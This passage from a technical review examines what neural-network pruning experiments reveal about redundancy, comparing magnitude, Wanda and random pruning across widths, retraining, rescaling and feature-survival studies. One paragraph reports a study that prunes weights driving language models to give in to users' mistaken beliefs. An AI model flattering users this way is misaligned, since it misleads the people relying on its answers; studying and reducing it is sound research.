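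Some models tolerate pruning less well. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning. Wanda is not always the better method, though. In Gemma 3 1B, removing 20% of the weights raised perplexity from 64.2 to 286 with Wanda, but only to 93.8 with magnitude pruning. Gemma's perplexity was suspiciously high before pruning, which may indicate a measurement problem.

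Pruning every layer equally also hides differences between layers. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B on average, starting at 20% in the early layers and rising to 60% from the middle onward. Compared with equal pruning, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. A curve for equal pruning therefore partly reflects the layers most sensitive to losing weights.

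### What a random curve would add

All three methods in these comparisons select which weights to remove. Without a random-pruning curve for the same model, we can't tell how many of the inputs carrying each feature are spare.

Success at 50% also doesn't prove that half the inputs are unused. In a node like Koyuncu's, with normally distributed weights and independent inputs, every input contributes, but the weakest half accounts for only 7% of the variance of the sum. Removing that half causes a typical error of √0.07, or about 27%, which may be tolerable.

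Random pruning would distinguish this case from one in which each signal arrives on many redundant inputs. If the experimenter rescales the surviving weights, randomly removing only about 7% of the weights on these independent inputs causes the same 27% error. If each signal instead arrives on ten equal inputs, random pruning has to remove about 42% of the weights to cause that much error. It would therefore be strong evidence for redundancy if a language model tolerated random removal of 40% of its weights. Failure at 10% would suggest that Wanda works mainly by keeping the strongest inputs.

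In a language model, Sager and colleagues randomly deleted nodes rather than single weights. They trained the model, which had 30 million parameters, on simple stories, using the same kind of weight decay as in the addition networks. About 24% of the nodes between its attention layers ended up nearly unused. Balancing each node's weight decay against its gradient reduced this to 1.3% and raised the score for tolerance of random deletion from 0.42 to 0.49. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, only 0.9% of the nodes were nearly unused, and the tolerance score was again 0.49. In this small model, at least, the way the training method applied weight decay caused most of the nearly unused nodes.

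## What happens to the needed inputs when a network is made wider

Suppose a task needs only 100,000 weights, and a network with 250,000 weights learns to do it using just that many. Its effective density is 40%. A network with a million weights could also use only 100,000 and set the rest to zero, for an effective density of 10%. Widening would then add only dispensable weights, as an extreme version of the subset reading predicts. If training instead spreads each feature over all available inputs, the number of weights that must survive pruning should grow with the network.

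### Effective density at different widths

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested whether this core of necessary weights stays the same size. They trained small image classifiers at 0.1 to 5 times their default width. One was a fully connected network for recognizing handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 nodes at the default width. After training, they repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer and measured accuracy, without retraining. They measured effective density at the point where accuracy had fallen by 5%.

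| Width | Weights before pruning | Effective density | Density with a fixed core | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | 622,000 |

The widest network still had more weights after pruning than the network of width 2 had before pruning. The fixed-core column instead assumes that every network needs the same number of weights as the default-width network does.

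Widening the network adds nodes to the first hidden layer, but each node there still has 784 inputs, one per pixel. Each node in the second hidden layer has 300 inputs at width 1 and 1,500 at width 5. At the point of failure, nodes in the second layer had on average about 130 inputs left at width 1 and about 480 at width 5.

Schoots and colleagues also tested a ResNet and a convolutional network, whose early nodes each take input from a small patch of the image. They trained the convolutional network with either Adam or Adagrad, which also adjusts the step size for each weight.

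| Network | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 2 with a fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Adam | 77.8% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional, Adagrad | 55.8% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | 26.4% |

The ResNet's steady density is weak evidence of how many inputs each node needs, because doubling the network's width doubled both its nodes and its weights, so the average node had about as many inputs as before. In the convolutional network, doubling the width almost quadrupled the weights, and the average node had nearly twice as many inputs. With Adagrad, pruning still had to leave 29% of those inputs.

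When each node has very few inputs, the number of surviving weights can be a poor guide to the damage from pruning. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned network-intrusion detectors whose first layer had 32, 64 or 128 filters (nodes applied at every position in the input), each with three incoming weights. Even after retraining, the damage at a given number of surviving weights varied greatly with width. The fraction of filters with at least one input left was a better guide. If 38 weights survive at random, about 78% of filters keep an input in a layer of 32, but only about 27% do in a layer of 128.

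### Why the core might grow

Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations, one of which is that the initial weights determine the density. They drew these weights from a uniform distribution around zero, in which the smallest fraction p of the weights accounts for p³ of the total squared weight. The smallest half, for example, accounts for an eighth. If training leaves this distribution roughly intact and the inputs are independent and have equal variance, a node that can lose a fifth of its variance can lose the smallest 58% or so of its weights. Its effective density is then about 42%, whether it has 300 inputs or 1,500.

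To test this, Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of the weights before training with the smallest 40% afterwards. If the two sets were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all weights would be in both. They reported an overlap of 25.5% at width 0.1 and 3.1% at width 5 in the first layer of the fully connected network, and 58–60% at every width in the two convolutional layers of the networks trained with Adam. They concluded that initialization might help explain why the convolutional networks were dense, but not why the fully connected ones were.

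These figures are hard to interpret, because two sets that each contain 40% of the weights cannot share 59% of all weights. If the figures are instead percentages of the initially small weights, the overlap expected by chance is 40%. The convolutional layers are still above that level, but the last two layers of the same networks are below it, at 18–33%. The fall in the fully connected networks is also surprising, since individual weights usually change less during training in wider networks, which should increase the overlap. The comparison therefore somewhat supports the idea that small weights are left over from initialization, but only in the convolutional layers.

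Changing the initial weights had a modest effect. Glorot initialization draws them from between ±√(6/(n_in + n_out)), where n_in is the layer's number of inputs and n_out its number of nodes. He initialization uses ±√(6/n_in). In the first layer of the fully connected network, the Glorot limit falls from 0.074 at width 1 to 0.051 at width 5, while the He limit stays at 0.087. He initialization led to higher effective densities, and the gap in density grew with width, as did the gap between the limits. Schoots and colleagues judged the gap in density too small for initialization to be the main cause.

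Another explanation is that wider networks learn different functions, which take more weights to compute. Schoots and colleagues recorded which validation images each network classified correctly and plotted networks with similar records close together. The widest fully connected networks formed a cluster, while the narrowest differed greatly from one another. All of them were more than 90% accurate, however, so their records could differ on relatively few images. The convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width.

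The third explanation is that wider networks have less superposition, and their features have more nodes of their own. Schoots and colleagues cite experiments by Park in which doubling the width of a small network generally made its nodes more selective for particular classes. But the results were mixed when the networks were trained with plain gradient descent, which Schoots and colleagues used for their fully connected networks. Schoots and colleagues also did not measure selectivity themselves.

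The size of the core also depends on how strongly training penalizes the use of channels and layers. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), the core is the smallest subnetwork that preserves 98% of a network's above-chance accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced the core from 33 channels to seven and from six layers to two. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so it does little to favor a small solution even when one exists.

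### Prunable nodes and redundant nodes

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that wider networks are "not really that wide". It distinguished two kinds of dispensable node. Deleting a prunable node doesn't significantly change the network's output. A redundant node's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of other nodes in its layer. For example, if three nodes in a layer output a + b, a − b and b, each is redundant given the other two.

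A node can be prunable, redundant or both. Casper and colleagues showed this by doubling the width of a layer in three ways without changing what the network computes. Suppose the original layer has two nodes, with outgoing weights of 2 and 1. When they output 3 and 1, the next node receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A layer of four nodes can produce the same sum as follows:

- Prunable and redundant: the nodes output 3, 1, 3 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The last two nodes are copies of the first two, and deleting them changes nothing.
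- Only prunable: the last two nodes output unrelated signals, currently 5 and 4, and the outgoing weights are again 2, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting the new nodes changes nothing, but the other nodes cannot reproduce their outputs.
- Only redundant: the nodes output 3, 1, 3 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 51, 50.5, −49 and −49.5. The sum is 153 + 50.5 − 147 − 49.5 = 7. Every node has an exact copy, but deleting the third one raises the sum to 154.

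The weights in the last case come from splitting each original weight θ into (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2, with b = 100. A deletion does more damage when b is larger. Srinivas and Babu's surgery would still work, since adding the third node's weight to the first gives 51 − 49 = 2, the original weight.

A wide network may have no dispensable nodes, even if a narrow one could do the same job. Casper and colleagues give the example of data in which the first bit always indicates whether the number of ones among the other bits is odd. A network can get the answer with a single node that reads the first bit. A wider network can instead ignore that bit and compute the answer from the others, using a separate node for each pattern they can form, which takes eight nodes if there are three other bits.

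### Random deletion at different widths

Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter to four times their default width. To count prunable nodes, they deleted random sets of nodes without retraining and estimated how many they could remove before 20% of the network's answers changed. To count redundant nodes, they calculated how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variance in a layer's outputs and subtracted this from the number of nodes in the layer.

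The gain, g, is the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant nodes grows when the width doubles. If a network with 100 nodes can lose 20 of them and one with 200 can lose 60, the gain is 3. The prunable share rises from 20% to 30%, but the number of remaining nodes also grows, from 80 to 140. In untrained networks with independent random weights, the expected gain is 2, because deleting a given fraction of the nodes does the same damage at every width.

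The table gives the lowest and highest gains in each group of experiments. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Networks | Gain, prunable | Gain, redundant |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR10, with true or random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR10, with different regularization | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
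| AlexNet on CIFAR10, with different initial weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Small networks on synthetic data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

The gain for prunable nodes was above 2 in every case except ResNet56 trained on random labels. In the model with n, k and t, adding unused nodes could not have caused this. Suppose all 100 nodes of a layer carry a feature and the next layer needs 80 of them. About 20 nodes can then be deleted at random before the feature fails. If the layer also has 100 unused nodes, randomly deleting 40 of the 200 nodes removes about 20 carriers, so the number that can be deleted rises from 20 to 40, a gain of exactly 2. A higher gain means that t/k fell, so the wider networks had proportionally more spare carriers. This supports the redundancy reading, although Casper and colleagues use the word "redundant" for something else.

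Initialization affected which kind of dispensable node appeared. With Glorot initialization, wider AlexNets tolerated random deletion much better than narrow ones, while the correlations between nodes rose only slightly. With He initialization, which starts from larger weights, widening made the nodes much more correlated but improved tolerance less. The He result resembles the layer with only redundant nodes, in which copies exist but deleting one does harm. But in small networks with 10,000 inputs, Casper and colleagues found the most redundancy when the initial weights were smallest. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation made only modest differences to the AlexNets.

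### Fitting the two results together

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Schoots and colleagues rejected the idea that the core stays the same size as a network gets wider. In their fully connected networks and their convolutional networks trained with Adam, the core grew, but more slowly than the network. Casper and colleagues rejected the idea that the dispensable share stays the same. They found that the number of nodes that could not be pruned also grew with width, but less than doubled when the width doubled.

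The remaining difference is that effective density was almost flat in some of Schoots and colleagues' networks. Counting weights instead of nodes does not explain this, because it should make the same trend look steeper. If the share of nodes needed in each of two neighboring layers falls from 80% (80 of 100) to 70% (140 of 200), the share of the weights between them that belongs to the core falls from at most 64% to at most 49%.

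Pruning experiments can disagree about wider networks because some remove selected inputs and others remove inputs at random. Removing the smallest weights first gives an estimate of t/n, while random deletion gives an estimate of t/k. Suppose someone replaces every hidden node in a trained network with two copies and halves their outgoing weights, so that the output stays the same. A node that had four inputs with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 now has eight, with weights 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Removing the smaller half of the weights leaves the two strongest signals in both networks, so the damage and the effective density are the same. If half the inputs are deleted at random instead, the strongest signal disappears 50% of the time in the narrow network but only 21% of the time in the wide one, because both copies have to be deleted.

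Effective density can therefore stay constant while redundancy grows. A constant density counts against the idea that training keeps a fixed core and leaves the other weights small. But it does not show that the task requires more distinct signals in a wider network, because magnitude pruning cannot merge copies. In this example, surgery that merged the copies would shrink the wide network back to the narrow one.

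### Copies in trained networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found approximate copies in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers. They kept random subsets of that layer's nodes and applied the network's own output weights to them, rather than training a new probe as Nanda and colleagues did.

In a layer of 512 nodes trained to tell odd digits from even ones, about 50 random nodes were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. About 100 of 512 nodes were enough for CIFAR10, and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR100. These layers had roughly five to ten times as many nodes as the output needed to classify the training images.

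Test accuracy continued to improve with larger subsets. The excess error relative to the average of many networks fell in proportion to 1/√m for m nodes, so quadrupling the nodes halved it. Averaging measurements with independent noise would reduce error at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues confirmed that a large enough subset could reconstruct the rest of the layer almost perfectly, and that the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. A random subset also performed about as well as a whole network trained at that width. Beyond a certain width, extra nodes therefore mostly added copies of features the network already had. These copies aren't needed for accuracy on the training images, but they still improve accuracy on new ones.

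The copies appeared only when training used weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training set. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet still had about 8% training error with 8,192 nodes in its last hidden layer, and even 4,096 of them could not reproduce the others. A wide layer may therefore have no spare copies if the task is hard enough. Schoots and colleagues did not use weight decay, so such copying may not explain their results.

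### Theory and larger models

In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) proved that a fixed fraction of a trained network's weights can be removed with little error if suitable layers are wide enough. Qian and Klabjan's theorems showed no such benefit from width, but they required the pruned network to be accurate for every possible input, whereas El Cheairi and colleagues bounded the average error.

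A simplified version of the argument shows why width helps. Prune at random, keeping each weight with probability p, and rescale the survivors by 1/p. If no weight is larger than c/√n and the squares of the inputs add up to at most 1, the average squared error in a node's sum is at most

c²(1 − p) / (pn)

With c = 1 and p = 0.3, the typical error is at most 0.15 for 100 inputs and 0.015 for 10,000. The limit on each weight's size is essential, because it rules out nodes that depend on a few strong inputs. The full proof also uses a score to decide which weights to treat first. In El Cheairi and colleagues' simulations, which kept about 37% of the weights in the pruned layers, the error fell steadily as the networks became wider.

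Lastrucci and colleagues found that pruning harmed larger networks less, and that shallow, wide networks were the least sensitive to it. Deep, narrow networks were the most sensitive, probably because removing a few connections can cut off an entire path from input to output.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) removed nodes and attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) from transformers without changing the remaining weights. They optimized the order of removal to minimize damage. When they removed enough to halve the computation, the smallest model in one family of image classifiers lost 33.2 percentage points of accuracy and the largest lost 5.3. In another family, the losses were 26.1 and 1.8 points. The larger models are deeper as well as wider, so width may not be the only cause.

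When Simoncini and colleagues removed 40% of the computation from one image model, its accuracy depended heavily on the order of removal. It was 4.2% when they ranked the parts by weight magnitude, 14.7% when they ranked them at random and 69.1% with their optimized order. Schoots and colleagues might therefore have found smaller cores in their wide networks if they had used a better score than magnitude.

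Larger text models were not consistently easier to prune. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 18.0, 19.5 and 15.7 points on a set of language tests when 60% of the computation was removed. Even with an optimized order of removal, a model 13 times as large could spare only a slightly larger share of its nodes and heads.

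## Why different networks can give the same pruning curve

A pruning curve depends on the experimenter's procedure as well as the network. Simoncini and colleagues got very different accuracies from one model just by changing the order of removal. A network with many spare carriers can also give the same curve as one with none, even with ideal selected pruning. Real experiments add further reasons why curves can match.

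### Retraining can build a new solution

Suppose a node gets a feature from one input, although ten other inputs also carry it. If random pruning removes that one input, the node loses the feature, but retraining can restore it by raising the weight on one of the other ten. After retraining, the node looks as robust as one that used all 11 inputs from the start.

*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) repeatedly removes the weakest connections of two small classifiers and retrains the rest until the networks fail. Up to 98% of the connections could be removed with little loss of performance. But retraining reorganizes the remaining weights each time, so the result shows that the architecture can do the task with 2% of its connections, not that the original network relied on only 2%.

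The simplest control is to measure performance before and after retraining. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025), which studies networks that learn to generate new examples of their training data, also compares pruned networks with networks trained from the start with the same fraction of connections missing. In that study, retraining could not fully reverse the damage from pruning. A curve measured after retraining therefore depends partly on what the original network lost and partly on what the remaining connections can learn.

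Another control is to retrain an unpruned copy. When Zhang did this with a vision transformer, accuracy on individual classes changed with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. When 70% of the weights were also pruned, the standard deviation was 5.7 points. Both figures include some noise because each class had only 50 test images, but comparing the pruned network only with the original would have made changes caused by retraining look like effects of pruning.

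Leaving out refitting can mislead too. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden nodes to imitate a fixed "teacher" with ten. The task required only ten hidden nodes, but without refitting, the number of weights that pruning had to keep continued to grow as the students got wider than the teacher, much like the core in Schoots and colleagues' experiments.

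Matveev and colleagues then recalculated the best output weights after each removal, without changing the rest of the network. The number of weights they had to keep stopped growing with width when they removed whole nodes, but still grew when they removed single weights. So at least some of the apparent need for more weights arose because nothing compensated for the removed nodes. However, the output layer holds about half of these student networks' weights, so recalculating it is a large change to the network.

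### Rescaling and bias correction

Even multiplying all the surviving weights by the same number can reverse an experiment's result. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) pruned recurrent networks, whose nodes feed their outputs back to one another over time. The networks had learned eight tasks that involved memory, timing and choosing between stimuli. The table shows the share of the original performance that remained without retraining, averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 80% of connections. Guessing gives roughly 0.1.

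| Connections kept | Survivors unchanged | Survivors divided by the fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Largest | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The first column suggests that these networks have almost no spare connections and that choosing the right ones to keep is essential, but the second suggests that a random selection does fairly well.

As a simplified example, suppose a signal circulates through a loop of connections that together pass it on at full strength. Removing half of the connections at random halves the signal on each trip, leaving only 0.1% after ten trips. Doubling the remaining weights restores the signal's strength on average. Magnitude pruning removes the weakest connections, so the signal loses less strength. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest half contains about 80% of the total absolute weight, and doubling it gives 160%. If the signal grows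 in proportion, it is more than 100 times too strong after ten trips.

But total weight is only part of the explanation. When Senthil and Chaudhuri rescaled the largest connections to restore the original total exactly, performance was 0.35, still worse than with no rescaling.

The noise-prune rule keeps each connection with a probability that depends on its estimated importance, and divides the weight of each connection it keeps by that probability. If ten connections carry the same signal and each has a 20% chance of being kept, about two remain, each with five times its original weight. A fixed cutoff might remove all ten, because each is unimportant as long as the others are there.

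Noise-prune preserved 0.86 of performance. To separate the choice of connections from their rescaling, Senthil and Chaudhuri used the same importance scores with a fixed cutoff and left the remaining connections unchanged. This preserved 0.75, only slightly more than the 0.69 for magnitude pruning. Sampling and rescaling with magnitude as the score gave 0.86 again. The choice of connections still mattered, because randomly reassigning noise-prune's probabilities among the connections reduced the result to 0.34. But most of noise-prune's advantage over magnitude pruning came from sampling and rescaling rather than from better identifying the connections the network uses.

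Pruning can also shift the average of a node's weighted sum. Many image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts an average from each node's sum and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. Suppose the stored values are 10 and 2, and pruning halves the average sum to 5. The normalized value now averages (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5 instead of 0, so a ReLU sets almost every output to zero, even though the surviving inputs may still carry the feature.

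Recomputing the stored values repairs this without changing any weights. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025), recomputing them with 6,400 training images substantially improved the accuracy of a MobileNet that had lost 80% of its weights. The correction can also change the shape of the curve. In *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), recomputing the values from 2,000 samples did more harm than good until about 40% of the weights were gone, and helped after that. It did harm at first because the new estimates were noisy and pruning had shifted the true values very little.

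One way to deal with this is to apply the same simple correction at every point and show the curve with and without it. *Relative Repairability* (2026) uses a fixed correction in this way, as a measuring instrument. It multiplies a node's weights by roughly

√(variance before pruning / variance after pruning)

and then measures the remaining distortion. If the variance has fallen from 4 to 1, the factor is 2. If it has fallen almost to zero, the factor would be enormous and would mostly amplify noise, so the procedure reduces it. Damage that disappears after rescaling was a change in the strength of signals. Damage that remains is more likely to mean that signals were lost.

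### One small layer can decide the curve

A pruned network may fail because of damage to a tiny part of it. Biswas's intrusion detector with 64 first-layer filters is an extreme example. It sorts network traffic into 34 types, and only 192 of its about 29,000 weights are in the first layer. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer leaves the first layer with 38 weights and disconnects almost half its filters from the input.

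Biswas measured performance with a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally. When Biswas pruned 80% of every layer except the first, the score fell from 0.542 to 0.529. With the first layer pruned too, it fell to 0.271, even after retraining. Keeping 154 more weights therefore prevented about 95% of the drop. The score of a fully connected detector pruned to slightly fewer weights overall fell by only 0.013, but it fell by 0.323 when Biswas also cut the detector's first layer to 38 weights.

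To find out whether the number of weights or their arrangement mattered, Biswas chose by hand which first-layer weights to keep. One arrangement kept whole filters, and another spread the weights over as many filters as possible. Biswas always pruned 80% of the weights in the other layers.

| First-layer weights kept | Arrangement | Filters still connected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | Whole filters | 32 | 0.329 |
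| 96 | Largest weights | 58 | 0.487 |
| 96 | Spread out | 64 | 0.523 |
| 38 | Whole filters | 13 | 0.067 |
| 38 | Largest weights | 35 | 0.271 |
| 38 | Spread out | 38 | 0.225 |

Spreading the weights out almost eliminated the damage when there were 96 of them, but with 38 it was no better than keeping the largest, probably because a filter with one weight can only rescale a single input value. All three networks in each group would have the same horizontal position on a pruning curve.

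Biswas also tested whether the pruned network had lost the information it needed. For each class the network no longer recognized, Biswas trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer. Given one example from the class and one from outside it, each probe ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time, on average only 0.7 percentage points below a probe on the unpruned network. Retraining only the final layer raised the pruned network's score from 0.271 to 0.526. Recomputing the stored normalization values instead, without changing any weights, raised it to 0.502. Nearly all of this second gain came from the first layer, where the stored averages of a few filters were wrong.

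The collapse therefore shows little about how many inputs carry each class. But Biswas applied the probes after retraining, so they don't show that the original network had more inputs carrying each class than it needed. Before retraining, the pruned network scored 0.008, and recomputing the normalization values did not help.

An experimenter can check for such bottlenecks by pruning one layer at a time and counting how many nodes in each layer still have an input. A single magnitude cutoff for the whole network also prevented the collapse here, because it left the first layer with 71% of its weights.

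### Scores that misjudge weights

Pruning weights by a score gives only an upper bound on the number a network needs, because a better score might find a smaller set that is sufficient.

A weight's magnitude can be a poor guide to its importance, even among the largest weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) concerns super weights, a few individual weights whose removal ruins a language model. In OLMo-7B, setting them to zero raised perplexity about 4,400-fold. But in several other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting the largest weights to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, which does have super weights.

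Matveev and colleagues' experiments suggest that the bound can be loose. They counted how many independent directions in weight space a student needed to perform well. Each added hidden node brought 21 new weights and biases, but raised the count by about 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher and by only 1.7 once it was wider. None of their three pruning methods showed this slowdown without refitting. However, each direction combines all the weights, so a network that needs few directions may still have no small set of weights that could perform well on its own.

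Scores computed one weight at a time handle redundancy especially poorly, because removing either of two interchangeable connections has little effect while the other is in place. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own scores in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, noting that two weights can have small effects separately but a large effect together.

Their study also contains a useful control. They looked for weights that make language models give in to a user's mistaken belief. For each weight w they estimated how much less likely such answers would become without it, using

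score = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the model's error in predicting those answers. They excluded the weights that mattered most for other tasks and set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions on which the model gave in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%.

Targeted pruning could have had this effect because the weights it removed were unusually large or lay in sensitive parts of the network. To test this, Shapira and colleagues sorted the weights of each matrix into ten groups by magnitude and removed as many random weights from each group as targeted pruning had. The model still gave in on 57.4% of questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, targeted pruning lowered the share from 51.3% to 29.4%, while removing the matched random weights lowered it only to 50.8%. The effect therefore depended on which weights they removed, and not just on how many there were, how large they were or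 which matrices they were in.

The control is weaker evidence about redundancy, because a model with billions of weights could lose 1,000 random ones with little harm on either reading. It is also hard to extend to a full pruning curve. Magnitude pruning removes every weight below a cutoff, which leaves no other weights of the same size to sample as a control. With a score such as Wanda's, which also depends on the inputs, the control can match the pruned weights in size only if pruning removes no more than half the weights in each group.

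### Measures that miss the damage

Networks can also have similar curves because the measure of performance is too coarse. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 test results for models compressed in various ways. In 145 of them, accuracy was exactly the same as for the original model, but in half of those, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong ones became right.

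Counting changed outputs avoids this cancellation. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. At each position in a text, let p be the original probability of a possible next word and q the new one. The total variation is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and pruning swaps them, the total variation distance (TV) is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 and the model's first choice changes. Averaged over many positions, TV was close to the fraction of first choices that changed, with a median ratio of 1.05.

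The number of first choices that pruning changes does not show how harmful those changes are. In Gemma 3 4B, Felicio compared magnitude pruning and Wanda at levels where they altered the model's probabilities equally and changed nearly the same fraction of first choices. On mathematical word problems, magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. Studies should therefore report task accuracy as well as the fraction of first choices changed.

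The choice of test also matters. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that can pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when asked directly. Biswas's collapsed detector improved slightly on a score for telling attacks from harmless traffic, from 0.969 to 0.972. It missed fewer attacks but flagged 82% of harmless traffic, up from 32%.

An average over many tasks can hide the loss of features that have few carriers. Suppose a test depends equally on 100 features. For 95 of them, the relevant node has 200 carriers and needs 50; for the other five, it has ten and needs nine. Removing 30% of the weights at random leaves the 95 features intact, but each of the other five has only about a 15% chance of surviving. The network loses about four features and still scores about 96%. Losses in real models are similarly uneven. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites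 earlier studies in which compression disproportionately harmed performance on rare examples, knowledge-intensive tasks and languages with little training data.

A pruning curve may also be flat because the network has spare circuits, rather than because each node has spare inputs. If two circuits can produce the same answer, pruning can disable every node in one of them without affecting accuracy, even if each node needs all of the inputs that carry its feature. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) identifies cases in which pruning silences a circuit or reverses its effect, and warns that redundant computation elsewhere may conceal this. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found backup responses in models of every size it covered, although larger models compensated for a smaller share of comparable losses.

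### Inputs that stand in for one another

Casper and colleagues' redundant nodes were weighted sums of other nodes, so the others could replace them exactly. Much weaker relationships are enough to affect a pruning curve. Suppose a node that detects dogs adds two inputs, one for fur and one for floppy ears. Each input has a variance of 1, and their correlation in the test images is 0.8. Without the ear input, the sum still has a correlation of 0.95 with its original value. If the inputs were uncorrelated, that figure would be only 0.71. Removing the ear input has little effect because fur and floppy ears usually occur together, although neither input is a copy of the other.

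Whether this counts as redundancy depends on the feature. Both inputs carry information about dogs, but only one carries information about floppy ears, so only "dog" is encoded redundantly.

Refitting makes the effect stronger. Suppose a node uses only the fur input, and ten other inputs each have a correlation of 0.8 with it but otherwise vary independently. If the experimenter removes the fur input without refitting, the node loses its signal. Refitting the remaining weights lets the other ten inputs together recover about 95% of the signal's variance. The curve after refitting would suggest that many inputs carried the signal in the original node, although it used only one.

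Testing a pruned network on unusual examples can reveal whether it has replaced one feature with another that usually accompanies it. If the network recognizes ordinary dogs but fails on dogs with fur and upright ears, it has made such a replacement.

Correlations also depend on how the experimenter measures them. Noise-prune treats a positive connection as less important if the two nodes it joins rise and fall together, since they probably share inputs or influence each other by other routes. The connection's score is its weight times the variance of the difference between the nodes' activities. If each node's activity has a variance of 1, the variance of the difference is 2 when the activities are uncorrelated and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9. With the same weight, the connection is then a tenth as likely to stay.

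Senthil and Chaudhuri normally measured these correlations while feeding random noise into the network. When they used only task inputs, the share of performance preserved fell by 0.107. This is probably because a task can make two nodes active together even if the network has no other route between them. Removing the connection between such nodes does more harm than expected from their correlation.

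## Tests that follow single features instead of overall accuracy

A network can lose some of its features with little change in accuracy, as in the example where five of 100 features had almost no spare carriers. To find out which features survive, researchers have to look for them inside the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, which Bereska and colleagues used to count features. The autoencoder finds recurring patterns, each with a direction that researchers treat as an estimate of one of the network's features.

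### Which features survive pruning

Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on the channels in the middle of three small language models, before and after pruning the models by magnitude or with Wanda. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B had 9,216 features for 1,152 channels, with 64 features active at a time. A feature of the unpruned model counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match and were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.7).

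When 30% of the weights of Gemma 2 2B were removed, 79.4% of the features survived with Wanda and 21.3% with magnitude pruning. Rarely active features survived best. The table compares the 20% of features that were active least often with the 20% that were active most often.

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
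| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 comparisons, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent, and in four more it nearly did.

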